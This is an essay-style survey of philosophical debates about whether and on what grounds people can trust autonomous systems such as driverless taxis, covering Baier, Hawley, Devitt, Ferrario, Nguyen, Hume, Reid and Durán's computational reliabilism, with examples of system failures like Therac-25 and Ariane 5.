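# Trusting autonomous systems for reasons: track record and the pooled judgement of experts

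## What it means to trust an autonomous system

An autonomous system is a robot, vehicle or computer program that acts without moment-to-moment human control and may adapt to its surroundings. Examples include driverless taxis, self-driving mining trucks and the software that controls parts of an offshore drilling operation. These systems do work that used to need a person's attention, so the owner, operator or passenger has to decide whether to let them work unsupervised. Philosophers, engineers and psychologists discuss that decision as a matter of trust.

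An autonomous system selects data, weighs uncertain readings from cameras and other sensors, and chooses among actions. Many such systems also learn, so they may behave differently in a year's time than they did during testing. An automatic machine, by contrast, runs through a fixed routine towards a goal its builders set in advance. Karakuri, the traditional mechanical dolls of Japan, move in complicated ways, but anyone who knows the mechanism can predict the next movement. The term "autonomous" can apply to a whole machine or to one function inside it. For example, a car may steer itself but run its wipers on a timer.

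### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

To rely on something is to act on the assumption that it will work, whatever one thinks of it. In *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Ferrario (2025) adopts the philosopher Sanford Goldberg's definition, under which people can rely on persons, artefacts and natural processes. A traveller can rely on the ticket seller, a cook on the microwave door and a sailor on the tide without having formed a belief about whether they will work as expected.

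Trust involves more than reliance, though philosophers disagree about what else it involves. In *Trust and Antitrust*, the 1986 paper that shaped the modern debate, Annette Baier wrote that "we can still rely where we no longer trust." She imagined shoppers who learn that someone has poisoned food at the local shop but keep buying there, with suspicion and anxiety, because they have nowhere else to go.

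People can use a system without trusting it, so usage figures alone don't establish trust. Nickel (2011), in *Trust in Technological Systems*, discusses an electronic voting system in the United Arab Emirates, where the rulers' courts appointed the few thousand citizens who could vote. A 2007 paper on the system described the lack of recount requests and recorded fraud as perhaps the clearest indicator of voters' trust. Nickel objects that citizens could hardly avoid the system without leaving the country, and that people may go along with something they merely tolerate.

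Trust is an attitude of the person who trusts, while trustworthiness is a quality of whoever or whatever is trusted. A machine is trustworthy if it has the properties that make it reasonable to rely on it without constant checking. Either can exist without the other. In *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, Durán and Pozzi (2025) give the case of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for more than twenty years without any medical qualification. Her patients very likely trusted her, though she did not deserve it. Engineers use the narrower notion of reliability, which is the probability that an item does its job without failing, under given conditions and over a given time.

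Trust also involves a particular task. Durán and Pozzi write the relation as "x trusts y to do z". A patient may trust a physician to write a prescription but not to repair a car. In Baier's version, one person trusts another with something valued and usually leaves the other some discretion over how to look after it. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has exceeded that discretion, however kind his intentions. With a machine, one has to state the conditions as well as the task, just as the engineers do for reliability. "This taxi is trustworthy" is incomplete because it specifies neither. Evidence could support or refute the claim that the taxi can carry passengers across the mapped part of the city, in daylight and light rain, with nobody at the wheel.

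### Devitt's proposal

In a 2018 account of where trust in autonomous systems should come from, the philosopher Kate Devitt distinguishes implicit trust, which rests on feeling, habit or appearance, from explicit trust, which people hold for reasons they can state and examine. A robot's large eyes or pleasant synthetic voice can produce implicit trust in someone who knows nothing about how the robot performs. Explicit trust has to come from experience over time and from reasons to judge trustworthiness.

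Perhaps no single person has enough reasons to judge a complex system. Devitt proposes that teams of experts, including regulators, designers, engineers and users, should supply them. An outsider may then trust the machine partly because those teams have proved trustworthy in their own field. Some designs are too new to have much of a track record. For these, she thinks people can't rely on extrapolation from the record alone and must also infer the best explanation of whatever evidence they have.

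Devitt describes explicit trust as growing out of our experience of people, and then extends the idea to machines. Many philosophers think it can't be extended this way, because a machine is the wrong kind of thing to trust.

### The case against trusting machines

Baier's argument starts from the difference between disappointment and betrayal. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, as the story goes, used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have felt disappointed, but he would not have let them down, since they had only counted on his routine. A breach of trust can amount to betrayal because trusting someone means depending on their good will, which a machine does not have.

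Katherine Hawley based trust on commitment, whereas Baier had based it on good will. For Hawley, a person who trusts a friend to post a letter believes that the friend is committed to posting it and relies on her to honour the commitment. *Making Trust Safe for AI* (Viehoff, 2023) sets out the matching account of distrust, in which a person believes that the commitment exists but chooses not to rely on it. Where there is no commitment, neither trust nor distrust is appropriate. Hawley's example was a shelf, which we rely on to hold books.

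*Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) reduces arguments of this kind to three steps. An entity is trustworthy only if it has the right motives or good will, or adheres to moral obligations, towards the person who trusts it. AI systems lack motives, good will and moral obligations. Therefore AI systems cannot be trustworthy. Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the expert group behind the European Commission's ethics guidelines for AI, put the conclusion more bluntly in 2019, calling the guiding idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense". Oddly, if the conclusion holds, no machine is *un*trustworthy either, not even one that regularly injures its users, because machines would not be the kind of thing to which the distinction applies.

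Nickel, Franssen and Kroes had similarly concluded in 2010 that any usable notion of trustworthy technology would have to differ greatly from trust between people. If to trust is simply to calculate that the other party will probably perform, then people can trust machines. But this trust does not differ in principle from an engineer's judgement of reliability, and, as Durán and Pozzi report the objection, it does not explain why a breach of trust provokes blame. If to trust is instead to attribute motives, the blame is explained, but the notion does not apply straightforwardly to machines.

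The first premise of the three-step argument is the easiest to challenge, because it is doubtful that trust requires good will even between people. Onora O'Neill pointed out that a patient may trust a doctor purely for her professionalism, and Richard Holton noted that a confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will without trusting the victim. A defender can reply that machines also lack the rival candidates (commitment, responsiveness, a sense of obligation). This reply has some force, but it shows only that these philosophers drew all the candidates from cases of trust between people.

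The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that talk of trusting AI helps companies blame the software for harms they should answer for themselves. Her argument is about the effects of such talk, so someone could accept it and still hold that trust in machines makes sense.

### The case for trusting machines

Several philosophers now defend accounts of trust that do not require the trusted thing to have a mind. Ferrario, Loi and Viganò proposed in 2020 that a person trusts a system, in a simple sense, when she is willing to rely on it without seeking further information about its abilities. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, C. Thi Nguyen defends a related view of one form of trust, which he places alongside the kind we have in people.

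Viehoff compares these accounts with the older ones on four tests. A good account should separate trust from reliance, explain how trust can be rational and how it supports cooperation, make sense of the feelings that follow a breach, and explain distrust. Viehoff doubts that the older accounts have a clear advantage on feelings, even though objects can't literally betray anyone. When a student misses an online office hour, the teacher's trust has failed, but the teacher feels only mild annoyance, which is far too weak to call betrayal. A violinist whose bow fails during a concert feels something worse than disappointment. He suggests that both cases involve the shock of an expectation suddenly reversed, which objects can cause as well as people can.

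The newer accounts have problems of their own. If trusting means relying without checking, then Kant's neighbours did trust him once they stopped thinking about it, yet Baier used the example to show that they did not. Durán and Pozzi raise a related objection to Ferrario, Loi and Viganò. Much ordinary reliance involves no monitoring, so they ask why ceasing to monitor should turn reliance into trust. Viehoff finds no account clearly best on his four tests.

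Viehoff does give a reason to prefer the wider concept. If people cannot trust a machine, they cannot distrust it either. They can only decline to rely on it, and they cannot do even that if a large company has installed the system and left them no alternative. Viehoff thinks people in this position need the language of distrust to express anger and demand an answer. One might object that "this thing is unreliable, and you are responsible for it" conveys the complaint well enough. Viehoff accepts that the effects of either way of speaking are partly an empirical matter and hard to predict.

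By the end of 2025 Ferrario had changed his approach and called it "somewhat disheartening" that the debate was still going on. He now treats reliance as the basic relation and trust as a quantity attached to it. People should want their reliance on an AI system to be appropriate, efficient, and grounded in what the system can really do. Trust measures the efficiency, which is roughly how little monitoring a person has to do while still relying appropriately. Wherever there is reliance, then, there is some degree of trust. The scheme is attractive because researchers can measure a quantity of this sort. Its drawback is that the shoppers in Baier's poisoned shop example, who rely without trusting, now count as having a low level of trust.

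### The bridge and its builders

Another view is that trust applies only to people, so trusting a machine means trusting the people behind it. On this view, a driver who trusts a bridge not to crumble really trusts those who built it and those who maintain it. The philosopher Margit Sutrop likewise says that talk of trust in AI is talk of trust in the individuals and institutions that develop, deploy and use it.

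Nickel thinks this account is incomplete. He argues from the principle that I can trust something to perform in a particular way only if there is a real possibility that I, or someone I care about, could rely on it to do so. When I turn the key in a Honda, I rely on the ignition to fire. Honda's employees made the car, but they do not fire the ignition, so I do not rely on them to fire it. By the principle, I do not trust them to fire it either, and so it is the car that I trust to start.

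The argument refutes the claim that trust in a machine is only trust in its makers. It does not refute the weaker claim that the driver trusts Honda to have designed and tested the ignition properly and also counts on the ignition itself.

According to Nickel, a driver starting her car judges it likely enough to start to be worth relying on. She also takes herself to be entitled to this, in the everyday sense in which a car is "supposed to" start. Nickel's evidence is how people feel when things fail. A gambler who has bet on heads is not justified in being angry with a coin that lands tails, but he may fairly be annoyed with a coin that a vending machine fails to register. He had something at stake in both cases, but the coin failed to do what coins are for only in the vending machine.

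Companies build most complex machines, which is a further problem for the builders view. Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, says that Hawley was sceptical about trust in groups, mainly because she thought that the distinction between trust and reliance does not apply to them. If she was right, someone who looks to the taxi company instead of the taxi still has not found a party she can trust in the full sense. Durán and Pozzi, by contrast, expect accounts of trust in persons to extend to bodies such as the World Health Organization without great difficulty.

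### A shelf, a rope and a taxi

These views disagree about whether the owner of a bookshelf trusts it, but she would check the same screws whichever view is right. Baier and Hawley would say she merely relies on it. Nguyen would say she trusts it once she has stopped wondering whether it will hold, and Nickel would say she trusts it if she also feels entitled to have it hold. On the builders view, she trusts whoever screwed it to the wall.

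Nguyen's example of a climber deciding about an old rope separates these accounts more sharply. The manufacturer's good intentions hardly matter by then compared with the use and abuse the rope has been through since it left the factory, so the builders view is little help. The older accounts do better, since they allow that the climber relies on the rope and trusts the friend who inspected it. But they have no term for the difference between a climber who has stopped thinking about the rope and one who tests it at every move. That difference is important because the first climber is more exposed if the rope is bad.

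The driverless taxi differs from both objects because it makes choices. It decides when to brake and whether to give way, with the passenger's safety at stake, so it has something like the discretion that Baier found in trust between people. Nickel's 2022 account builds on this feature. Applied to the taxi, it says that the passenger hands over discretion and expects the vehicle to serve its proper function, while the designers take any blame for failure. This account fits the taxi best of the views discussed here, but Viehoff fairly objects that if the blame belongs to the designers, perhaps the passenger was trusting them all along.

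The taxi also poses a difficulty for the builders view. Durán and Pozzi note that when a system learns, it is not always clear how far its engineers could have foreseen a particular instance of bad behaviour. A passenger can hardly have trusted them to make the taxi brake well at a junction they never considered. But she can still have trusted them to test how the taxi learns before putting it on the road, so the objection reduces the builders' part in her trust but doesn't remove it.

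Hawley's account requires the taxi to owe its passenger something, and treating the taxi as an agent in a minimal sense does not establish that obligation. Starke and colleagues, as Durán and Pozzi report, attribute minimal agency to AI systems and support the idea with the example of the Berlin key, which its owner cannot take out of the lock without locking the door. Perhaps the key counts as an agent in this sense because it contributes to a purpose, but a notion of agency that includes a door key is too weak to show that a taxi has obligations.

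### What depends on the dispute

Some later questions about autonomous systems depend on which account of trust is right. One is whether honesty and good motives can ever be reasons to trust the machine, or only reasons to trust the people behind it. Devitt, whose model of trust combines competence with integrity, leans towards assigning the integrity to the people. Another is what researchers should measure. If trust is reliance without checking, an operator who monitors the instruments trusts less than one who has stopped looking. On Hawley's account, an operator could watch closely and still trust fully. Ferrario attributes part of the disorder in experimental work on trust in AI to this lack of an agreed concept.

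How much evidence is enough does not depend on whether machines can be trusted or only relied on. Durán and Pozzi observe that all the positions that allow trust in AI presuppose that the system is reliable to some degree, and those that forbid trust still permit reliance, which can be well or badly founded. They recommend settling reliability first. In Devitt's example, a robot that picks peppers may drop one in ten and still be worth having, but the same failure rate is unacceptable when the same software runs a rescue robot that lifts children from a boat. A follower of Baier and a follower of Ferrario would ask to see the same test results before using the rescue robot. Someone who refuses to use the word "trust" of machines can therefore read Devitt's proposal as being about well-founded reliance, and apply its points about honesty and character to the regulators, designers and engineers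 who vouch for the machine.

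## Trust with reasons and trust without them

Two passengers can trust the same driverless taxi on different grounds. One likes the look of the car and its calm voice. The other has read the operator's accident figures for that part of the city and knows how the cars cope with rain. Both will probably arrive safely, but only the second could explain why she expected to.

### Implicit and explicit trust

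In Devitt's terms, the first passenger's trust is implicit, since it rests on appearance, and the second's is explicit, since she can state her reasons. A person with explicit trust need not go over her reasons every time she uses the machine, as long as she could give them if asked. The machine may or may not deserve either kind of trust. A taxi with a pleasant voice may be excellent, and the passenger with the accident figures may have misread them. Rational trust is explicit trust whose reasons are good enough for what is at stake.

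Devitt describes implicit trust as a bodily response that precedes deliberate evaluation. Her simplest case is a monkey that climbs something tall to escape predators. Designers can produce a similar response on purpose. The builders of Kismet, an early social robot, gave it eyes, eyebrows and lips that could mimic human expressions, and the makers of PARO, a companion robot for elderly people, shaped it like a baby seal. Voices can have a similar effect. Tom Gruber, who headed advanced development for Apple's assistant Siri, said that a better voice "pulls the user in" and leads people to use the assistant more. A better voice does not make Siri's answers more accurate. Trusting PARO without reasons hardly matters, because its users lose very little if it malfunctions.

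Explicit trust draws on how a thing has behaved and on what other people report about it. Devitt gives the example of a sailor who trusts a ship's compass to find magnetic north as the waves rise and fall. If the sailor then lands on the wrong shore, she may suspect that iron nails near the compass have pulled the needle away from north.

Devitt's everyday example of trust without reasons is Google Maps. Many people follow its directions without knowing how the application works, how their phone works or how traffic affects the route, and don't seem to mind. But someone who can't explain how the application chooses a route may still have a good reason to follow it if it has got her to the right place two hundred times. Her trust is explicit if she would mention those journeys when asked why she trusts it. It is implicit if she follows the directions out of habit and would have no answer,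 even though the same journeys produced the habit.

### Simple, reflective and paradigmatic trust

*In AI We Trust Incrementally* (Ferrario, Loi and Viganò, 2019) presents a model of trust that separates whether a person has reasons to trust from whether she goes on checking. The model relates a person to the agent she relies on, the action she wants from it, the goal the action serves and the context. The paper calls checking "control" and defines it as collecting or processing further information about whether the agent is reliable.

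*Simple trust* is the willingness to rely on a system without planning to find out more about it. A person who has it may already have plenty of information, or none. Sometimes she has no time to find out more, as when a manager under pressure hands a task to a new colleague. In other cases she has no way to find out more, as in Ferrario and colleagues' example of a tourist who does not speak the language and follows a stranger's hand gestures towards his hotel. Simple trust requires no belief about trustworthiness, so even small children can have it.

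*Reflective trust* is the belief that the system is trustworthy, which for them means that its properties give the person objective reasons to rely on it without control. They measure reflective trust by the probability she assigns to this belief. *Paradigmatic trust* combines simple and reflective trust, and they think it is what most people mean by "trust". Since a person can have either component without the other, there are four possibilities.

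| | Believes the system is trustworthy | Does not believe it is trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| **Willing to rely on it without checking** | Paradigmatic trust | Simple trust only |
| **Not willing to rely on it without checking** | Reflective trust only | No trust |

Ferrario and colleagues call the two mixed cases "deviant" and suggest, as a psychological hypothesis, that both occur. Their example of reflective trust alone is two co-workers whose countries were once at war. Each concludes from their past work together that the other is trustworthy, but neither can overcome an instinctive suspicion. One person can also have different kinds of trust in the same machine. Their example is Diana, a data scientist who helped to build and test a company's prediction system. She has paradigmatic trust in its predictions because she understands how it produces them. Whether the system will benefit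 the company is a business question outside her training. She may have only simple trust that it will, going along with the project because it is her job.

The model gives an odd result for people who anxiously rely on something they can't check. Once the doors have closed, a nervous flyer can't learn anything more about the aircraft and doesn't plan to, so under the model she seems to have simple trust in it, even if she spends the whole flight wondering about the wings. On Nguyen's account she doesn't trust the aircraft, because trusting it requires her to stop wondering about it as well as stop looking for information.

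Reflective trust in this sense is close to explicit trust. Devitt uses "explicit", "reflective" and "rational" for the same thing, but it is better to distinguish them. As Ferrario and colleagues point out, reflective trust need not be well supported, since the person's belief about the system may be false. Someone who believes a rescue robot is trustworthy because it has kind eyes has reflective trust. If she can say that the eyes are her reason, she also has explicit trust. She doesn't have rational trust, because the eyes are no evidence about the robot's grip.

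Even a true belief of this kind may carry little information about the machine. Ferrario and colleagues count the lack of a better option among the reasons that can make something trustworthy for a particular person. A family deep in debt may have good reason to leave a child with an unknown babysitter, and a company that has to cut costs may have good reason to use a cheap, inaccurate AI system. They call such things relatively trustworthy, and they call a system absolutely trustworthy if even people with plenty of choice have reason to trust it. The distinction is useful, but it means that the family can be right to call the babysitter trustworthy while knowing nothing about her. Someone who wants to know whether a machine deserves trust needs reasons that concern the machine, not only her own lack of alternatives.

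### An older dispute about testimony

Philosophers have long argued over whether people need reasons to believe what others tell them. In *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), the Scottish philosopher David Hume held that we trust testimony only because we have observed that people's reports usually match the facts, since he saw no necessary link between a report and the event it describes. A wise person, he said, proportions belief to the evidence. A hundred observations on one side and fifty on the other leave the matter doubtful, while a hundred against one give fairly strong assurance. Hume's claim covers human testimony in general, so someone who has never met a witness can still draw on what she knows about other witnesses. Devitt presents him as making the narrower demand for the history of the particular speaker.

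Thomas Reid, in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), compared trust in testimony with perception. In his view, nature has given people a tendency to tell the truth and a matching tendency to believe what they hear. A hearer is therefore entitled to believe without reasons until she has cause for doubt. If people needed reasons before they could trust, he argued, most could not find them for "the thousandth part of what is told them."

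The philosopher Paul Faulkner takes a position between these two. He holds that a hearer needs reasons to trust the speaker in general, but not a further reason to trust each statement. Devitt illustrates why this general judgement matters with the boy who cried wolf, whom nobody believed the one time he was right.

Reid's view is the hardest to extend to machines. Nature has not disposed machines to tell us the truth, as Reid thought it had disposed people. We still tend to believe what we are told, though, and a company can exploit this with a friendly voice whether or not the answers are accurate. Reid's remark about the thousandth part does apply to machines, since most people can give few reasons for trusting the ones they use. A follower of Reid might add that we shouldn't require reasons for trust if nobody can meet the requirement. That would be a serious objection if each user had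 to find all the reasons herself, but she may be able to depend on reasons that other people have.

Reid also warned against relying on analogy where better evidence is available. The potato plant resembles the solanum, which he had heard was poisonous, so one might suspect potatoes too. But he had more direct evidence about potatoes and thought he ought to go by that. People deciding whether to follow a machine's directions can often get direct evidence too, by seeing where the directions lead.

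Hume's view is easier to extend to machines because it relies on nothing peculiar to human speakers. He treated reports as one more kind of event that we find, by experience, to go together with another kind. We can likewise compare an application's directions with the actual roads. Most of his grounds for suspecting a witness still apply. We have reason to doubt navigation systems when two of them give different directions, or a driverless taxi when the only people who vouch for it have an interest in selling it. The exception is the witness's manner. Hume was wary of people who hesitated or protested too much, but how confident a synthetic voice sounds depends on its designers. We also lack the long common experience of a new machine that we have of human testimony, and machines differ so much that we can learn little about the next one from experience of machines in general.

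Faulkner's rule about when to ask for reasons is useful too, since nobody can verify every turn on a route. His account of trust in the speaker is less helpful. As Nguyen summarises it, the person who trusts expects the other person to come through because he knows she is depending on him. A map application does not know that the driver is depending on it, so her general reasons for trusting it have to come from how it performs. Those reasons cover only the tasks and conditions in which someone has observed it, and an application that is reliable on city streets may be unreliable on farm tracks. The best position for machines is therefore probably a mixture, in which a user needs reasons of Hume's kind for trusting the system in a given use but not for trusting each thing it does.

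### Whether explicit trust is better

Looking for reasons to trust a person can offend them. Simpson (2023), in *Trust*, imagines someone who asks a stranger the way to the station, thanks him, and then asks the person standing next to him the same question. The stranger could justifiably feel slighted. Trusting someone beyond what the evidence supports can also do good, as when a shopkeeper puts a convicted petty thief on the till to give him a way back into society. Simpson nevertheless argues that trust should normally follow the evidence. His conclusion is easier to accept for machines, because a driver who checks a second map insults nobody and trusting faulty brakes doesn't improve them.

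Trust can follow the evidence even when users can't state that evidence, as when a habit grows out of two hundred good journeys. Being able to state it becomes valuable when something goes wrong or conditions change. A sailor who knows how a compass works knows that iron can spoil it, so she can look for iron nearby, remove it and trust the compass again. A sailor who trusts it from habit can only keep using it or give it up. Similarly, a driver who knows that her trust in a map rests on city journeys can notice, before she sets off across the moors, that her reasons don't apply to that trip. She can also explain her reasons to someone else, who can check them for weaknesses in a way they couldn't check a feeling of confidence.

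Devitt suggests that explicit reasons may also make judgements of trust more accurate, and cites research linking intelligence to success in judging whom to trust. This support is weak, because the research concerns trust between people and an intelligent person may judge well by intuition.

Nguyen gives the best argument for trusting without thinking about reasons. The unquestioning attitude he counts as trust combines a disposition to accept immediately that the thing will perform with a second disposition to set aside questions about that acceptance. He models it on Richard Holton's account of resolutions, in which a person intends to do something and also intends not to let anything deflect her. Contrary evidence can still break this trust, but it takes more evidence than it would to sway someone who is still deciding.

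Nguyen argues that people need this attitude because their attention is limited. One of his examples is a training method that Arno Ilgner devised for rock climbers. Beginners often know that modern ropes don't break in ordinary use, yet they can't stop worrying, and the worry makes them climb badly. Ilgner has them climb a little above their last anchor point and jump off repeatedly until they are bored. Then they climb slightly higher and do it again. The falls add evidence that the rope will hold, but their main purpose is to turn that evidence into a confidence the climber no longer thinks about. This lets her attend to the climb, when going over even excellent reasons for trusting the rope would distract her.

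A related worry is that the demand for reasons leads to constant checking, which leaves no room for trust. Someone who believes that a machine is trustworthy but verifies every output belongs in the bottom row of the table, with the suspicious co-workers. She also gets little benefit from the machine, since she does much of its work herself. Simpson counts freedom from monitoring among the practical advantages of trust between people, and it is at least as great an advantage with machines. Ferrario and colleagues even treat the effort of checking as a reason to trust. To examine an AI system properly, an ordinary user might have to study computer science and applied mathematics, and she may prefer to spend her time on other things. That gives her a reason to stop checking, but no evidence that the system works.

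### Reflecting at intervals

Both objections assume that a person who has reasons must keep consulting them. She could instead examine the machine carefully, decide to rely on it, stop checking, and examine it again later. Nguyen's account allows for this because he describes what trust is and leaves open how people come to trust. A climber can decide to trust a rope because it has held her many times, and then stop questioning it. Nguyen also thinks people should reflect before they adopt a new technology, and he calls a person "technologically gullible" if she eagerly builds each new device into her life without considering how it may change her or leave her exposed.

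Nguyen also separates questions about a source in general from questions about each thing it delivers. He imagines a researcher called Esi, who studies how memory fails. Her work involves doubting human memory, including her own, but she still goes to the doctor's at the time she remembers. Similarly, a safety engineer could spend the week looking for faults in a taxi's software and still read a book in the back seat on the way home.

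Explicit trust and unquestioning trust are therefore compatible, but combining them takes some care. Nguyen observes that people often remember a conclusion but forget the reasoning that supported it. A driver who compared three navigation systems two years ago may remember only that hers is "the good one", and by then her trust has become implicit. Unless someone has kept the reasons, she will have to start from scratch at the next review.

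She may also never do the review. Trusting without question involves setting questions aside, so a person who plans to look again "if something seems wrong" may not notice when something does. It is safer to decide in advance what will trigger the review, such as a date, a software update or a particular kind of near miss.

Software updates matter because they can change a machine without its users noticing. A climber knows roughly what her rope has been through, but Nguyen points out that the basic working of Google Search might change without its users knowing. It also depends on components from many other organisations, which revise them constantly. Ferrario and colleagues add that developers retrain some learning systems with every new piece of data, so the same customer may get different results at different times. They think a program that learns is arguably less trustworthy than one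 that does not, unless someone sufficiently controls the learning. A careful review in January is therefore a weak reason to leave a system unchecked in June if it has been retraining itself since.

How long a person can safely go without checking a system also depends on how quickly a failure does harm. A wrong turn from a map application usually delays the driver by a few minutes, and she will notice it. When Tesla introduced its self-driving mode, it required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, but Devitt reports that some deliberately disobeyed because they trusted the car not to need them. A failure in a self-driving car can kill within seconds. The driver has to keep watching, however good her reasons for thinking the car reliable, because its safety still depends partly on her. A passenger in the back of a driverless taxi can't help by watching, so she needs some assurance that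 other people are reviewing the system.

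## What counts as a good reason to trust a machine

A passenger who asks why she should trust a driverless taxi may hear that it rarely crashes, that engineers understand how it decides when to brake, or that the company behind it is honest. These reasons concern the taxi's reliability, workings and makers. They support trust in different ways, and how strong they need to be depends on what she stands to lose.

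### Reliability without seeing inside

Nobody can follow every step by which a large learning system reaches an answer. Durán and Jongsma point out in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021) that if someone stopped such a program midway, no person or group could explain its state or predict the next one. The philosopher Paul Humphreys called this epistemic opacity. If trust required someone to check each step, we could trust hardly any modern system.

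Juan Durán's solution to the problem is computational reliabilism, which adapts Alvin Goldman's theory of process reliabilism. On Goldman's theory, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Someone who sees a barn on a clear day is justified in believing it is there, even if she knows nothing about how eyes work. In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) holds that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable system generated it, and that a system is reliable if its outputs are correct most of the time. On this view, hospital staff are therefore justified in believing that a program has calculated the right dose of chemotherapy because it usually does, although they can't retrace the calculation.

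Durán uses "most of the time" to mean a tendency to give correct results across an appropriate range of cases, including cases that haven't yet come up. This is more than a good record. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) adds that this tendency gives users only defeasible reasons, which further evidence can overturn.

Since nobody can observe a tendency directly, Durán looks for outside indicators of it. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, listed four for computer simulations:

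- verification and validation, which compare the program's results with known solutions and with experimental data
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result is merely an artefact of how someone built the model
- the history of successful and unsuccessful implementations
- expert knowledge.

By 2026 Durán had regrouped the indicators under technical performance, the scientific knowledge built into the system, and scrutiny by scientists and the public. Indicators can also count against a machine. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients overdoses, had insufficiently tested software, cryptic error messages, and no backup mechanism to contain a software failure.

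Durán's main example of misleading accuracy is a neural network that two computer scientists, Wu and Zhang, built in 2016 to sort people into criminals and non-criminals by their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, and Durán puts the network's accuracy at about 95 per cent. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so it had apparently found some real pattern in the original photographs. Durán still denies that it was reliable, because crime depends on laws and social conditions and the network contained no theory of crime. Developers can also produce high accuracy by choosing convenient data and settings.

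By Durán's definition, a system can be reliable without a theory behind it, but it must be right most of the time across an "appropriate range of cases". The 95 per cent describes the photographs the researchers chose, and without an account of why faces should reveal crime, there is little reason to expect the same figure elsewhere. Scientific backing is therefore evidence that good performance will carry over to new cases. Good performance often doesn't carry over. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommends cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched the best judgement of local doctors.

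Durán admits he has no rule for weighing conflicting indicators. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (2026) adds that his theory puts too little emphasis on how the indicators confer reliability. So if a machine has excellent test results but a panel of experts is worried about it, an assessor can use the theory to establish that both count, but not to decide whether to switch the machine on.

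### Rare but serious errors

Humphreys objected that reliability can't depend only on how often a system is right. He imagined a man called Roger who identifies pictures of cubes almost perfectly but occasionally labels a cube a hippopotamus. Humphreys thought that after one such mistake we would doubt that Roger knew what a cube was, even though his score had barely changed. Likewise, a face-recognition program that has always found the right suspect might one day place an innocent person at a crime scene. Humphreys held that a single error this serious can make it wrong to keep calling the program reliable.

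Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, develop the objection with an oncologist who is right in 950 of 1,000 cases and an AI system that is right in 990. If the two disagree about whether a patient can have chemotherapy, going by accuracy alone would mean trusting the AI system. But accuracy doesn't measure what kinds of errors each makes. People know roughly how doctors go wrong because they make similar mistakes themselves. An AI system can make what Rathkopf and Heinrichs call strange errors, which look wildly wrong to people and arise from features of the input that people can't see or would think irrelevant. For example, researchers altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that it looked the same, and a network classified it as a gibbon with 99 per cent confidence.

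The objection combines two complaints, about severity and strangeness. Severity is easier to deal with, because an assessor can weigh errors as well as count them. Suppose that each correct decision adds one point and each ordinary error subtracts one. The oncologist's 1,000 decisions then score 950 − 50 = 900. If nine of the machine's ten errors are ordinary but the tenth subtracts 100 points, its decisions score 990 − 9 − 100 = 881. The oncologist scores higher despite making five times as many errors.

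Strange errors also matter because nobody can say in advance which inputs will produce them, so it is hard to estimate how often they will occur or to keep the machine away from those inputs. They are not necessarily more harmful than ordinary errors, since calling a cube a hippopotamus is no worse than calling it a pyramid if the consequences are the same, and someone who looks at the output will notice the hippopotamus sooner. Humphreys suggested counting a model as reliable only if no input could ever push its answer more than a set distance from the truth. Rathkopf and Heinrichs reply that no finite amount of testing could establish this, and that the rule might exclude the more accurate of two models.

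Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, accepts that the objection is serious but denies that a single terrible error always destroys the case for trusting a machine. Some errors are random, and he treats these as bad luck. To find out whether an error is random, he would run the algorithm at least twice under similar conditions. If the same error recurs, it is almost certainly systematic, and assessors should look for a fault in the indicators that made the system seem reliable.

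Some indicators hold only in certain conditions. Tests on uncovered faces are weak evidence of how well software handles people in surgical masks, so users should suspend their trust when people wear masks and resume it when the masks come off or the software improves. Others were the wrong indicators from the start, as accuracy was for the criminal-face network, and assessors must replace them when better ones become available. An indicator can also be missing. NarxCare, a program that scores patients' risk of misusing opioids, flagged a woman named Kathryn because it counted prescriptions for her pets as her own. Nobody had checked whether this could happen, and Durán relies on doctors and the wider scientific community to catch such cases.

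A reviewer of Durán's paper pointed out that after some failures, a system can't be run again. In 1996 the Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 37 seconds after launch. Its guidance software, which engineers had reused from Ariane 4, had tried to fit a 64-bit number for horizontal velocity into a 16-bit space. Durán answers that the indicator was wrong, since success on Ariane 4 was a poor reason to trust the software on a rocket with different flight dynamics.

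Durán's reply works well for masks and rockets, where engineers can state the condition that caused the trouble. It works less well for the panda. An image classifier usually gives the same answer each time it receives the same image, so a second run will show that the error is systematic but not which other images are affected. There is also a danger that people will redraw the boundary after every failure, for example by calling a taxi reliable everywhere except at the junctions where it has crashed. An exclusion is justified only if there is evidence for it besides the failure itself. Durán gives a good example in BenevolentAI, the system that identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. He still counts it as reliable for patients with healthy immune systems, because doctors know how the drug weakens the body's defences against other viruses. He concedes that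 his conditions probably won't cover every serious error.

### Understanding how the machine works

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of trust in an AI system by comparing them to patients' trust in doctors. Trust is *intrinsic* if it comes from the system's observable reasoning, like trust in a doctor who cites respectable studies for what she says. It is *extrinsic* if it comes from the system's observed behaviour, like trust in a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses.

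For intrinsic trust, the user has to understand how the system actually reasons, and that reasoning has to match her prior idea of good reasoning. A layperson may be able to follow every branch of a small decision tree for a specialist task, but this gives her no reason to trust it if she has no idea what a sensible decision would look like. Extrinsic trust amounts to trust in the evaluation. The evidence can come from test sets, results in actual use or an expert's opinion, and it supports trust only to the extent that the cases examined match those the user will face. Few users can judge that match themselves, and *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) makes developers and decision-making authorities responsible for showing that a model is reliable.

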